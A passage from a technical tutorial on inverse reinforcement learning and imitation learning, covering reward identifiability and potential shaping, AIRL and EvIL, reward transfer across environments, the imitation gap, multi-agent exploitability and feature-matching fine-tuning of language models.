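Suppose a second expert has the same reward and temperature as the first, but a discount factor of 0.9. The three rewards in the table now make different predictions: this expert should choose B 67%, 78% or 4% of the time. In general, if the reward is the first row plus a potential of $\Phi$ on B, the log of the odds of choosing B is

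$$\log 2 - (0.9 - 0.5)\,\Phi.$$

Observing how often the patient expert chooses B therefore determines $\Phi$, and with it the whole reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues proved the general theorem. Take two settings with the same states and actions, with discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ and dynamics $P$ and $\tilde P$. Call them *value-distinguishing* if the equations

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

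hold only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Each side is a change in the reward that would be undetectable in one of the settings, so the condition says that no change except a constant is undetectable in both. If it holds, then two maximum-entropy experts with the same reward reveal that reward up to a constant. (If no single reward fits both experts, the assumption that they share one was wrong.)

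With two rooms, a sticking door is enough to satisfy the condition, even with the same discount factor. In a building with 100 rooms, one sticking door is not enough, because any potential that is equal on both sides of that door remains undetectable. The actions must have sufficiently different results in many places.

The two settings must also differ by enough to measure. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the log-odds gives an error of 0.25 in the potential. With 0.5 and 0.51, the same log-odds error gives an error of 10 in the potential. We would also have to know both discount factors. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions.

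### Other ways to settle the reward

A deadline can help identify the reward, as a second environment can. Suppose the task in the two rooms consists of two decisions, starting in A, and nothing after them has any value. At the last decision only the immediate reward matters, so we can infer from the expert's choices in each room how much more it gains from one action than from the other. At the first decision the expert also considers which room it will be in next. Subtracting the immediate difference, which we already know, gives how much better B is than A as a place to make the last decision. These three differences determine all four rewards up to a constant.

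Kim and colleagues worked out when the reward can be recovered from behaviour if each action has only one possible outcome. A path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so comparing the probabilities of two paths gives the difference between their totals. Whether we can break the totals down into rewards for single steps depends on how varied the paths are. When outcomes are random, even the totals can be unrecoverable. For example, if a lottery decides the next room whatever the agent does, an expert who values room B at 10 more than room A behaves exactly like one with no preference. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random outcomes where the agent has enough distinct actions to control what happens next.

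Another way to narrow down the rewards is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-room example, the only such rewards that fit the expert are the one in the second row of the table and those that differ from it by a constant. When states follow a fixed rhythm, however, rewards that differ by more than a constant can still fit the same behaviour. For example, if a shift worker alternates between day and night and the discount factor is 0.5, adding 1 to every daytime reward and subtracting 2 from every night-time reward changes no decision.

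Economists usually fix the reward of one action, called the *anchor*, in each state. In a model of shoppers, for example, the anchor might be buying nothing, with a reward of zero. With an anchor, the formula for the reward becomes an equation for $V$ with a single solution. Kang describes this as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, but the choice of anchor still affects the recovered reward. If staying put is worth 0 in both rooms, our expert gains 1.39 by moving to B and loses 1.39 by moving to A. If choosing A is worth 0 in both rooms, choosing B is worth 0.69 in both. Both rewards fit the expert's behaviour, so the observer has to know which anchor is right. Van der Laan and colleagues generalised the method in 2026 so that an observer can instead fix the average reward over several actions, perhaps using a small sample of measured rewards.

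Adversarial training does not remove the need for these assumptions. A version of AIRL splits the discriminator's score into a reward and a potential-shaping term to learn the two separately. At a perfect match, the score equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which is only the first row of the table. Kang shows that the true reward can be extracted from it only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the environment is suitably connected and the match is exact.

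### When the ambiguity is harmless

We often don't need to know which reward is right. Skalse and colleagues propose that an ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer. The table applies this test to three uses, combining their results with those in Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

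| Use of the inferred reward | Optimal expert | Maximum-entropy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best policy in the same environment | Enough information | Enough information |
| Rank all policies in the same environment | Usually not enough | Enough information |
| Find the best policy with other dynamics or another discount factor | No guarantee | No guarantee |

An optimal expert who always picks the best of three options reveals nothing about which of the other two is better. A maximum-entropy expert does, by choosing the second-best more often than the worst. (What the last row means for transfer is a separate question.)

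Van der Laan and colleagues based a practical method on the second row. Every reward that fits differs from the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities by potential shaping, so that logarithm can replace the true reward when we compare policies. In the two-room example, moving to B and staying there beats staying in A by 1.39 under all three rewards in the earlier table. The method can also estimate how much better or worse off the same decision-maker would be after losing some of its options, for instance if a platform removed a product. It stops working if the dynamics or the discount factor change.

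Other kinds of data have different ambiguities, so combining them can help. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare short fragments of behaviour, and their errors follow a known softmax rule, the comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. For example, if a person prefers spending a step in B to spending one moving there, that preference rules out the third reward in the table. We learn less from comparisons without errors, because we need the error rate to infer how large a preference is.

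### When the expert is not rational

All these results assume that we know how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. People are not optimal, and nobody has shown that they maximise reward plus entropy. If we don't know how a person turns a reward into behaviour, the ambiguity is much worse. A person who walks to B and stays there may like B and plan well, like A and plan so badly that she always picks the worst action, or have no preference and go to B out of habit.

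Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner can't, in general, recover both the reward and the person's way of choosing by accepting the simplest combination that fits the behaviour. As Skalse and Abate describe the theorems, a learner that infers both from a single stream of behaviour and prefers overall simplicity always has degenerate solutions available. The two rooms suggest why, since reversing both the reward and the planning gives the same behaviour, and "always picks the worst" is hardly more complicated than "always picks the best".

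Researchers usually respond by bringing in outside knowledge about how people choose. They have built models of people who discount the future hyperbolically, and so overvalue immediate rewards, and of people who avoid or seek risk. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn a model of choice from data, in a separate step from learning the reward, but ran into serious practical difficulties. In experiments published in 2021, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. This suggests that gradually improving these models can help, even though no model of human choice will ever be exactly right.

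Skalse and Abate therefore asked which mistakes in the observer's model of the expert are harmless. A wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If the aim is only to find the best policy, the observer can model the expert as applying a softmax to the returns of its actions, calculated as if it behaved optimally afterwards. This works even if the model is wrong, as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and gives the best actions the highest probability. Assuming that the expert is perfectly optimal works only if that is exactly true.

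An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor or dynamics can infer a reward that produces very bad behaviour. Suppose an expert with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses B two thirds of the time, and the observer believes the discount factor is 0.5. All three rewards in the earlier table explain this behaviour under the observer's model. But an agent with the true discount factor does best under the third reward by staying in A, the opposite of what the expert prefers. Even an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can reverse the preference if the observer infers a reward with a potential of 100 on B.

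The result is a worst case because it includes every reward that fits the behaviour, however strange. An observer who considered only rewards that depend on the room would avoid this mistake and get only the size of the preference wrong. But the restriction helps only if the expert's reward has that form.

A small error in the estimated policy can also reverse the inferred preference. With a discount factor of 0.5, an expert chooses B 50.1% of the time if B is worth 0.01 more than A, and 49.9% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. Skalse and Abate proved that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. Their measure of error rescales rewards before comparing them, so reversing a weak preference counts as much as reversing a strong one. The two rooms are worth almost the same to the expert, but an agent that optimised the inferred reward without any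 randomness would go to the wrong one every time.

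## What happens when the learner's situation differs from the expert's?

A learner that visits the same states as the expert earns the same return, but only in the environment where the visits match. Suppose the agent in the two rooms has two buttons, "stay" and "move", and the expert presses "move" in A and "stay" in B. If someone then swaps the buttons' wiring, a learner that had matched the expert perfectly still presses "move" in A, which now keeps it there, so it never reaches B. Its policy specifies which button to press in each room under the old wiring, but not why the expert pressed it.

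A reward could explain why the expert behaved as it did. An agent that knew B was worth 1 per step and A was worth nothing could try out the changed actions until it discovered that "stay" now leads to B. Ng and Russell argued for inverse reinforcement learning on these grounds in 2000. But an inferred reward may explain the demonstrations perfectly and still fail to favour the right behaviour after the change.

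### An exit from room B

The shaped reward in the two-room example adds a potential of 10 on B to the true reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, it gives 5 for moving from A to B and −4 for each step staying in B, and it ranks policies the same way the true reward does. We can now add an exit to room B that ends the episode with a reward of 0.

| Choice in room B | True reward | Shaped reward, exit worth 0 | Shaped reward, exit shaped too |
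|---|---|---|---|
| Stay forever | 2 | −8 | −8 |
| Take the exit | 0 | 0 | −10 |

An agent that optimises the true reward stays, while one that optimises the shaped reward leaves. If the second agent starts in A, it first goes to B to collect the 5, a trip that earns nothing under the true reward.

Shaping does no harm as long as the agent later loses every gain in potential. Leaving B should subtract the 10 the agent has gained, as in the last column, where staying is again better by 2. No expert ever used the exit, so the demonstrations could not show this penalty.

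Swapping the wires causes a similar problem if the reward depends on which button the agent presses. Pressing "move" in A would still earn 5, so the agent would press it forever, for a return of 10, without leaving A. If the 5 depended on arriving in B instead, the new wiring would do no harm.

Adding a constant to the reward also matters when episodes can end. If we subtract 3 from the true reward in both rooms, staying in B forever has a return of −4, so leaving looks better. The observer therefore needs to know the value of ending the episode on the same scale as the reward.

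### Separating the reward from the shaping

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) tries to learn the reward and the shaping as two separate functions, so that an engineer can keep the first and throw away the second. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from GAIL's discriminator but give it a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi_L(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

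Here $\pi_L$ is the learner's policy, and $g$ and $h$ are neural networks. The learner's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi_L$, so the learner maximises $f$ plus its causal entropy.

At a perfect match $f$ equals $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, which on its own only restates the expert's policy. But suppose the true reward $r$ depends only on the state, each action has a single outcome, and the expert maximises reward plus causal entropy. Then

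$$\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

which has the same form as $f$. The network $g$ can therefore equal the true reward, with $h$ equal to the value function.

For the expert who chooses B two thirds of the time, one solution has $g$ equal to −1.10 in A and 0.29 in B, and $h$ equal to 0 in A and 1.39 in B. Staying in B then scores $0.29 + 0.5 \times 1.39 - 1.39 = -0.41$, which is the logarithm of two thirds. Discarding $h$ leaves a reward that favours B by 1.39, which matches the true preference.

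This works only if no other split between $g$ and $h$ fits. Changing $h$ by some function $F$ would require $g$ to absorb $F(s) - \gamma F(s')$. Since $g$ can depend only on $s$, $F$ must have the same value at every state that can follow $s$. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all the states are linked, $F$ must be constant, and $g$ is right up to a constant. The two rooms meet this condition because room A can lead to A or B, but the shift worker who alternates between day and night does not, because day leads only to night.

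The condition is not enough when outcomes are random. Choosing the next room by lottery links A and B, but it also hides the expert's preference.

Fu and colleagues first tried the method on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where it recovered the true reward. When they changed the dynamics, an agent trained on the recovered reward was optimal, while one trained on a reward that could also depend on the action was only slightly better than a random policy.

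They then ran two harder tests. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, but the opening in the wall moved from left to right after the demonstrations. In the second, they shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", after it had learned to run. The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

| What the agent used in the new setting | Maze | Ant |
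|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, reward depends on the state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The other AIRL reward was no better than GAIL's frozen policy, because it also led the agent along the old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn its body and crawl forward on its hind legs, but it scored less than half as much as it did with the true reward.

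Restricting the reward to states hurts performance when the true reward depends on actions or when the restricted network is harder to train. On the unmodified HalfCheetah robot, AIRL scored 1,839 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811. An engineer who doesn't expect the environment to change would do better without the restriction.

### Rewards that cannot train a new agent

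In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested whether a recovered reward could train a new policy even in the environment it came from. They ran a GAIL-style method on simulated robots with 100 demonstrations per robot, kept the final reward, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. On Ant, the new agent's true return was negative. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the new agents stopped improving well below the expert's level.

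A new agent can fail to learn from the final reward of adversarial training even if the original imitation succeeded. That reward only has to correct the final learner's remaining mistakes. A new agent starts with random movements and visits states that the final learner stopped visiting long ago. Training may have overwritten what the discriminator learned about those states, or may never have included them. Older methods avoided this problem by solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for every reward they considered.

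Sapora and colleagues made three main changes, which they call IRL++. They trained the discriminator on all the learner's past runs. They averaged the rewards from five discriminators, each trained on data from a different learner. And they sometimes reset a learner to a random policy, less often as training went on, so that the discriminators kept training on data from unskilled learners. New agents trained on the resulting rewards did much better, but they still learned slowly on Walker and the ant.

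The slowness has a different cause, which is that the training objective does not favour rewards that are easy to learn from. Imitation compares the returns of two policies, and potential shaping does not affect that comparison. EvIL therefore adds a potential chosen to speed up learning. In each of 300 generations, it tries 64 random variations of the potential, trains a fresh agent with each, and moves towards the variations under which agents earned the most over the course of training. This takes more than 19,000 training runs, although most cover only the early part of training. Sapora and colleagues recommend the method only where a simulator that takes little compute to run is available.

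With the added potential, new agents matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. On the ant, they scored thousands of points more than agents trained on the ordinary recovered reward. The expert's value function, the standard choice of potential, helped only on the ant and slowed learning on the other three robots. Sapora and colleagues suspect that this value function was accurate only in states a skilled agent visits.

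EvIL also did better than IRL++ when 5% of actions were random or the robots had different limb lengths, and IRL++ did better than behavioural cloning. The comparison with cloning is less informative, because only the reward-based agents trained in the new environment. EvIL's added potential cannot cause the problem with the exit, because the program computes it from the states the agent actually enters and makes it cancel over a complete run.

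### How different must the demonstrations be?

Restricting the reward to states is one way to make it transfer. Another is to observe two experts who share a reward but act under sufficiently different dynamics, as in Cao and colleagues' theorem. In 2022, Rolland and colleagues turned the theorem's condition into a test of the rank of a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics.

The test gives only a yes or no, and a yes can be misleading with real data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, one of which yields 1 more reward per step than the other. In the first environment, the next state is purely random. The second is the same, except that one action in one state makes the worse state slightly more likely. The pair of environments passes the test no matter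 how small this effect is.

If the expert's action changes the probability of reaching the better next state by only one percentage point and the discount factor is 0.9, a maximum-entropy expert picks the better action 50.2% of the time, while an expert with the opposite preference picks it 49.8% of the time. An observer would need roughly 50,000 choices in that state to tell them apart. With less data, the observer could infer the reward with its sign reversed, and an agent with real control over its next state would then choose the wrong state.

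Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the test with an angle. Each expert narrows the reward down to a set of candidates, like a line on a map, and the true reward lies where the lines cross. Errors in the data widen the lines into bands. If they cross at a shallow angle, the bands overlap over a long stretch, and the reward could be anywhere in it. (All environments share one undetectable change, adding a constant, so the relevant angle is the second smallest between the two sets.) If $\theta$ is this angle, the bound on the loss in a new environment grows with

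$$\frac{1}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}.$$

It is 66 times as large at 10 degrees as at 90 degrees. They also proved that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments close to the original, as measured by the largest angle.

In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's experiment, experts crossed a grid while wind sometimes pushed them off course, north in one environment and east in the other. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the recovered reward then worked better with a south wind and with rearranged controls. The theoretical guarantee, which they describe as a worst case, is very loose by comparison. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a temperature of 1, the bound contains a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million.

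An engineer who can easily change the environment might as well choose the most informative settings. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can vary the weight of an object more easily than it can get another demonstration from a skilled operator. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for choosing these settings. It first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests the next one in the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

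After $n$ rounds, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, however many environments there are. In experiments, Villin and colleagues' method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's temperature is known. In an environment outside the available set, some error can remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees, because demonstrations in the available environments may not reveal the part of the reward that matters there.

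### Carrying the reward across

Even after an engineer has decided which reward to use, errors in estimating it can make the new policy worse. The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward from the demonstrations and then optimise that estimate in the new environment as if it were exact. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) propose solving the estimation and optimisation problems together.

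Their method writes one set of equations for the old environment, linking the expert's choices to the reward, and another for the new environment, linking the reward to the value of each action. With finite data, a fitted solution never satisfies the first set exactly. The two-stage procedure passes the remaining misfit directly into the reward used in the new environment. The joint method lets the second set of equations influence how the first is solved. Near the correct solution, a small misfit in the old environment then has no first-order effect on the new values, so halving the misfit cuts its effect to about a quarter. Mistakes about the old environment's dynamics still affect the new values.

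Hao and colleagues tested both procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. They had 2,500 expert episodes from the original dynamics and 25,000 ordinary episodes from altered dynamics. The joint method reduced the average squared error in the value of a state from 83.4 to 6.7. But the resulting decisions hardly improved, and the loss compared with the best policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The more accurate values would help someone predicting outcomes more than someone who only wanted a treatment policy.

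The method assumes that the observer has picked the right reward from those that fit. In the sepsis experiment, this meant fixing the reward for giving no treatment. In the two-room example, the choice of which reward to fix can change the prediction considerably. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert who chooses B two thirds of the time would choose it 53% of the time if staying put is worth 0 in both rooms, but still 67% of the time if choosing A is worth 0 in both rooms.

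### When the expert knows more than the learner

Sometimes the environment is the same, but the learner can't sense everything the expert can. A person picking fruit can feel whether it is ripe. A robot that has only a camera should turn a doubtful fruit to look at it from all sides, but no demonstration shows this because the person never needed to. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, study this *imitation gap* with a version of a classic puzzle.

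Two doors hide gold and a tiger. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. The expert knows where the gold is and always opens that door. The learner does not know, but it can listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1. An observer who does not know where the tiger is sees the expert open each door half the time. A learner that copies this behaviour gets an average reward of −45, if we ignore discounting. If listening always reveals the tiger, a learner that listens first gets a total reward of 9.

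Matching the states that follow does not solve the problem either. In each run, the expert visits the gold once and never visits the tiger. A learner that guesses averages half a visit to each, so its visit counts differ from the expert's by a total of one. A learner that listens always reaches the gold, but it also visits a listening state once, which the expert never does, so its total difference is also one. By this measure, meeting the tiger in half of all runs is no worse than listening once in every run.

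The demonstrations cannot show what listening costs, so Vuorio and colleagues have the designer supply this information. Their method has three steps:

1. Infer a reward from the demonstrations, taking into account that each expert knew its own situation.
2. Rescale this reward to a known range, and assign a reward to the exploratory states, such as those the agent reaches by listening.
3. Train a policy that depends on everything the agent has observed in the run, and maximises its expected return given what it still doesn't know.

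The first step matters even when the learner has nothing to explore. In one test, a pleasant route was closed 90% of the time, and experts took it when it was open and an unpleasant route otherwise. A method that ignored the closures inferred that experts liked the unpleasant route, while one that inferred each expert's situation recovered a reward as useful as the true one.

How much the agent explores depends on the reward assigned in the second step. The agent listens forever if exploratory states are rewarded as much as the gold, and guesses if they are rewarded very little. When listening always reveals the tiger, it is worthwhile at any penalty below 55, so a rough estimate is enough. When hearing is unreliable, the penalty also determines how many times the agent should listen. In a larger maze that the agent saw as images, a range of intermediate values gave about the same return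 as a hand-built reward, while an agent without this extra information picked its first door at random.

Designers of such a system therefore have to know in advance which states are safe to explore and roughly how large the penalty for exploring should be. In the experiments, the agent also had an exact rule for updating its beliefs about the hidden situation. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. With their method, the designer specifies the penalty for gathering information instead of a complete reward.

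### Misleading clues and different bodies

Extra information can also mislead a learner. Suppose a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking in the recordings, so a cloned policy may learn to brake only when the light is on. When that policy drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never brakes. Researchers call this *causal confusion* because the learner mistakes an effect of the action for its cause. Matching visited states gives some protection, since a car that never brakes soon reaches states that the expert never visited.

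An inferred reward can also depend on misleading features of the demonstrations. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, consider recordings from several experts who do the same task in different styles. If most of them take a scenic road, a discriminator trained on the pooled data may reward being on that road, and an agent trained on that reward will still look for the road after the map has changed. They instead keep each expert's data separate and penalise the reward for relying on features whose connection with expert behaviour varies from one expert to another. They report that policies trained on the resulting rewards did better under altered dynamics, but the method cannot detect a habit that all the experts share.

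A learner whose body differs from the expert's also faces different dynamics, even in the same surroundings. For example, a weak robot might fail to open the door between the two rooms on a quarter of its attempts. The expert spends one discounted step in A and one in B. The robot cannot match this, because even if it always tries to leave A, it spends $\tfrac87$ discounted steps in A and $\tfrac67$ in B. Always trying to leave A gives the closest match available, and it is also the best policy if B is the better room.

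With more complicated bodies, the policy that matches the expert most closely may not be the best one. The ant with two disabled legs had to crawl in a posture that the healthy ant never used, so comparing joint angles would have penalised the only gait that worked. Engineers can instead compare only features the two bodies share, such as the position and speed of the torso. But they then have to decide which features matter, and if they leave one out, the learner can again match the expert perfectly and still behave poorly.

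### When other agents respond

A learner's environment also includes other agents, which can change their behaviour in response to the learner. For example, two sellers share a market, and each earns 1 per step while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole market and earns 2 for that step, but its rival then starts a permanent price war in which both earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the price high returns 10 and undercutting returns 2, so neither seller undercuts. Their strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

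Recordings of these sellers contain only high prices. A learner trained on them can match every state and action exactly without learning how to respond to an undercut. If it keeps charging the high price, an opponent can undercut it at every step for a return of 20, and the learner's return falls from 10 to 0.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) adapt an example from Tang and colleagues (2024) to prove, in *Matching Multiple Experts*, that this can happen even if the match is exact. They measure how exploitable a set of policies is by the most that any player could gain by changing only its own policy. After an exact match, this gain can still grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the fastest that any difference in returns can grow. For the sellers, it equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10.

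If the experts visit every state, matching their state-action pairs recovers their policies and therefore the equilibrium, but matching states alone is not enough. Bergerault and colleagues describe a three-state game in which two players who coordinate earn an average of $\tfrac23$ each per step. Under another pair of policies, the players spend the same share of time in each state but each lose 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the difference is 16.7 per player over a run.

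A small matching error is therefore no evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. It is also generally not possible to calculate the lowest exploitability consistent with a given error. Bergerault and colleagues proved that, even when the game's rules and rewards are fully known, this calculation is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium from scratch, and nobody knows an efficient method for doing that.

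The guarantee returns if every expert has a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the others do. For $n$ players, the most that any of them can gain by deviating is then at most

$$\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average difference between a learner's action probabilities and its expert's, summed over actions, for the player with the largest difference. With two players, a discount factor of 0.9 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the bound is 4. Returns can differ by as much as 20 if rewards lie between −1 and 1. The sellers have no dominant strategy, because a high price is sensible only against a rival who would retaliate.

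Many games fall between these extremes. Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to them by adding a term that measures how much a player's best response changes when the other players' policies change slightly. They argue that some randomness in play tends to make this term smaller. They also suggest adding demonstrations of suboptimal play to the data. For the sellers, this would mean recording what happens after somebody cuts the price.

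## What does matching do for language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In imitation learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. Developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations by raising the probability of each token the expert wrote, given the expert's text up to that point. This method, *supervised fine-tuning*, is behavioural cloning. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also defines an occupancy measure over pairs of text and next token.

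### Each text has only one history

The dynamics are known and deterministic, because choosing a token adds it to the end of the text. The model can therefore practise without a robot or a simulator, although generating text takes time. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) found that, for a model with 3 billion parameters, an ordinary fine-tuning update took 1.0 second and generating a batch of text took 1.8 seconds.

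Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so each state records everything that came before it. Suppose an expert begins half of her letters with "good morning", a quarter with "good evening" and a quarter with "hello there". She reaches the state "good" in three quarters of her letters and "good morning" in half, so after "good" she must choose "morning" two thirds of the time. Unlike in the ring of three rooms, the state distribution therefore determines the policy and the probability of every complete text.

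Long texts almost never repeat, so matching methods again compare features or train a discriminator instead of counting visits. If they score the model's own writing, they can also penalise the compounding errors that don't arise during supervised fine-tuning.

A model that can only add tokens can't return to the expert's states after a mistake. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is why practice improved accuracy little in their tests. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) adds a backspace action that lets the model delete a token and recover.

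The dynamics are known only while the model writes alone. In a conversation, the next part of the text may come from a user or a program, and the model can't predict it with certainty.

### Which token earned the reward?

Suppose the expert maximises total reward plus causal entropy, without discounting. Unlimited demonstrations would then determine the difference in total reward between any two answers to the same prompt, but not how each total is divided among the tokens. The same is true of other tasks where each action has only one outcome.

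For example, suppose the reward is 3 for "good", followed by 0 for "morning" or −1 for "evening". Moving the 3 from the first word to the second changes the rewards to 0 for "good", 3 for "morning" and 2 for "evening". The totals are still 3 for "good morning" and 2 for "good evening", so the expert writes the same letters. This change is potential shaping, with a potential of −3 on the text "good".

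In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of IQ-Learn when there is no discounting and no extra penalty on the reward. The fine-tuned model's log probabilities can therefore serve as a reward for each token. Xu and colleagues used a cloned policy's log probabilities in the same way.

Log probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short texts. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log probabilities of a half-trained copy of the model. When they inserted an error into the solution of an overtime-pay problem, the score was low at the wrong digit. Reinforcement learning with this score also improved on supervised fine-tuning for the four models they tested. However, the subtraction changes the totals for complete texts, so the new score isn't equivalent to the original reward.

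### An early test

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GAIL and IQ-Learn on summarisation and mathematics problems, and also tried IQ-Learn on translation. Their version of IQ-Learn minimises

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\left[\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\right]^2,$$

averaged over the expert's tokens. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The expression in brackets is the reward that the policy and the value function $V$ imply, so the second term discourages large implied rewards. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives supervised fine-tuning again.

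IQ-Learn produced small gains in task performance and larger gains in the variety of the model's answers. It worked without any practice. Adding practice made the answers even more varied but hardly improved accuracy on mathematics problems. GAIL had to start from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning, and it was very hard to stabilise on a second family of models.

### Matching the features of an answer

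Energy-based fine-tuning, from Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, brings Abbeel and Ng's method to text, but matches the average features separately for each prompt. Let $c$ be the text so far, $y$ the expert's continuation and $\hat y$ the model's. The *feature-matching loss* is

$$\mathbb{E}_c \left\| \mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\left[\phi(c,\hat y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\phi(c,y)\right] \right\|^2.$$

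The features $\phi$ come from the *feature network*, a copy of the model made before training. For each text, the network's activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth form one long list of numbers. The feature network stays frozen, so the model can't lower the loss by changing how the features are computed.

A dataset usually contains only one expert continuation for each context. Comparing the model's average with that single example adds a constant to the loss, equal to how much the expert's own continuations vary. The constant doesn't affect training, but even a perfect model would have a measured loss above zero because of it.

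To reduce the loss, the model writes several continuations and uses reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r(\hat y) = 2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\phi(y) - 2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\left[\phi(\tilde y)\right],$$

where $\tilde y$ is another continuation by the same model. The first part, the *alignment term*, is high when the continuation resembles the expert's. The *diversity term* lowers the reward of a continuation that resembles what the model usually writes. Together they weight the features by the expert's value minus the model's average, much as the projection algorithm does.

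Suppose the expert answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, while the model answers A 90% of the time. Each answer has its own indicator feature. The alignment term averages 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so that term alone would train the model to answer A every time. Adding the diversity term changes the average rewards to −0.6 for A and 0.6 for B, which pushes the model towards B. Both average rewards reach zero when the model answers A 60% of the time, as the expert does.

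Jelassi and colleagues compared the method with supervised fine-tuning and with *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100,000 programming problems with reference solutions, and the program checked the model's code by running unit tests. *Cross-entropy* in the table is the average negative log probability the model gives to each token of unseen expert text, so lower is better. The accuracy columns show how often the model's most likely answer was right, and how often at least one of 16 attempts was.

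| Method | Accuracy | At least one of 16 right | Cross-entropy | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Verifiable rewards | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Energy-based fine-tuning was slightly more accurate than training with unit tests, although it didn't use any information about whether an answer was correct. Training with unit tests more than doubled the cross-entropy, so the model became much worse at predicting expert code even as it got better at solving problems. The one advantage of training with unit tests was that, when it started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, a single random attempt was right 52.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for energy-based fine-tuning.

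Surprisingly, energy-based fine-tuning achieved a lower cross-entropy than supervised fine-tuning, which minimises cross-entropy directly. The version in the table includes some ordinary fine-tuning loss, but feature matching alone also beat supervised fine-tuning, with a cross-entropy of about 0.25. Jelassi and colleagues credit rescaling the features so that no direction dominates, which makes the loss approximate a divergence between whole continuations.

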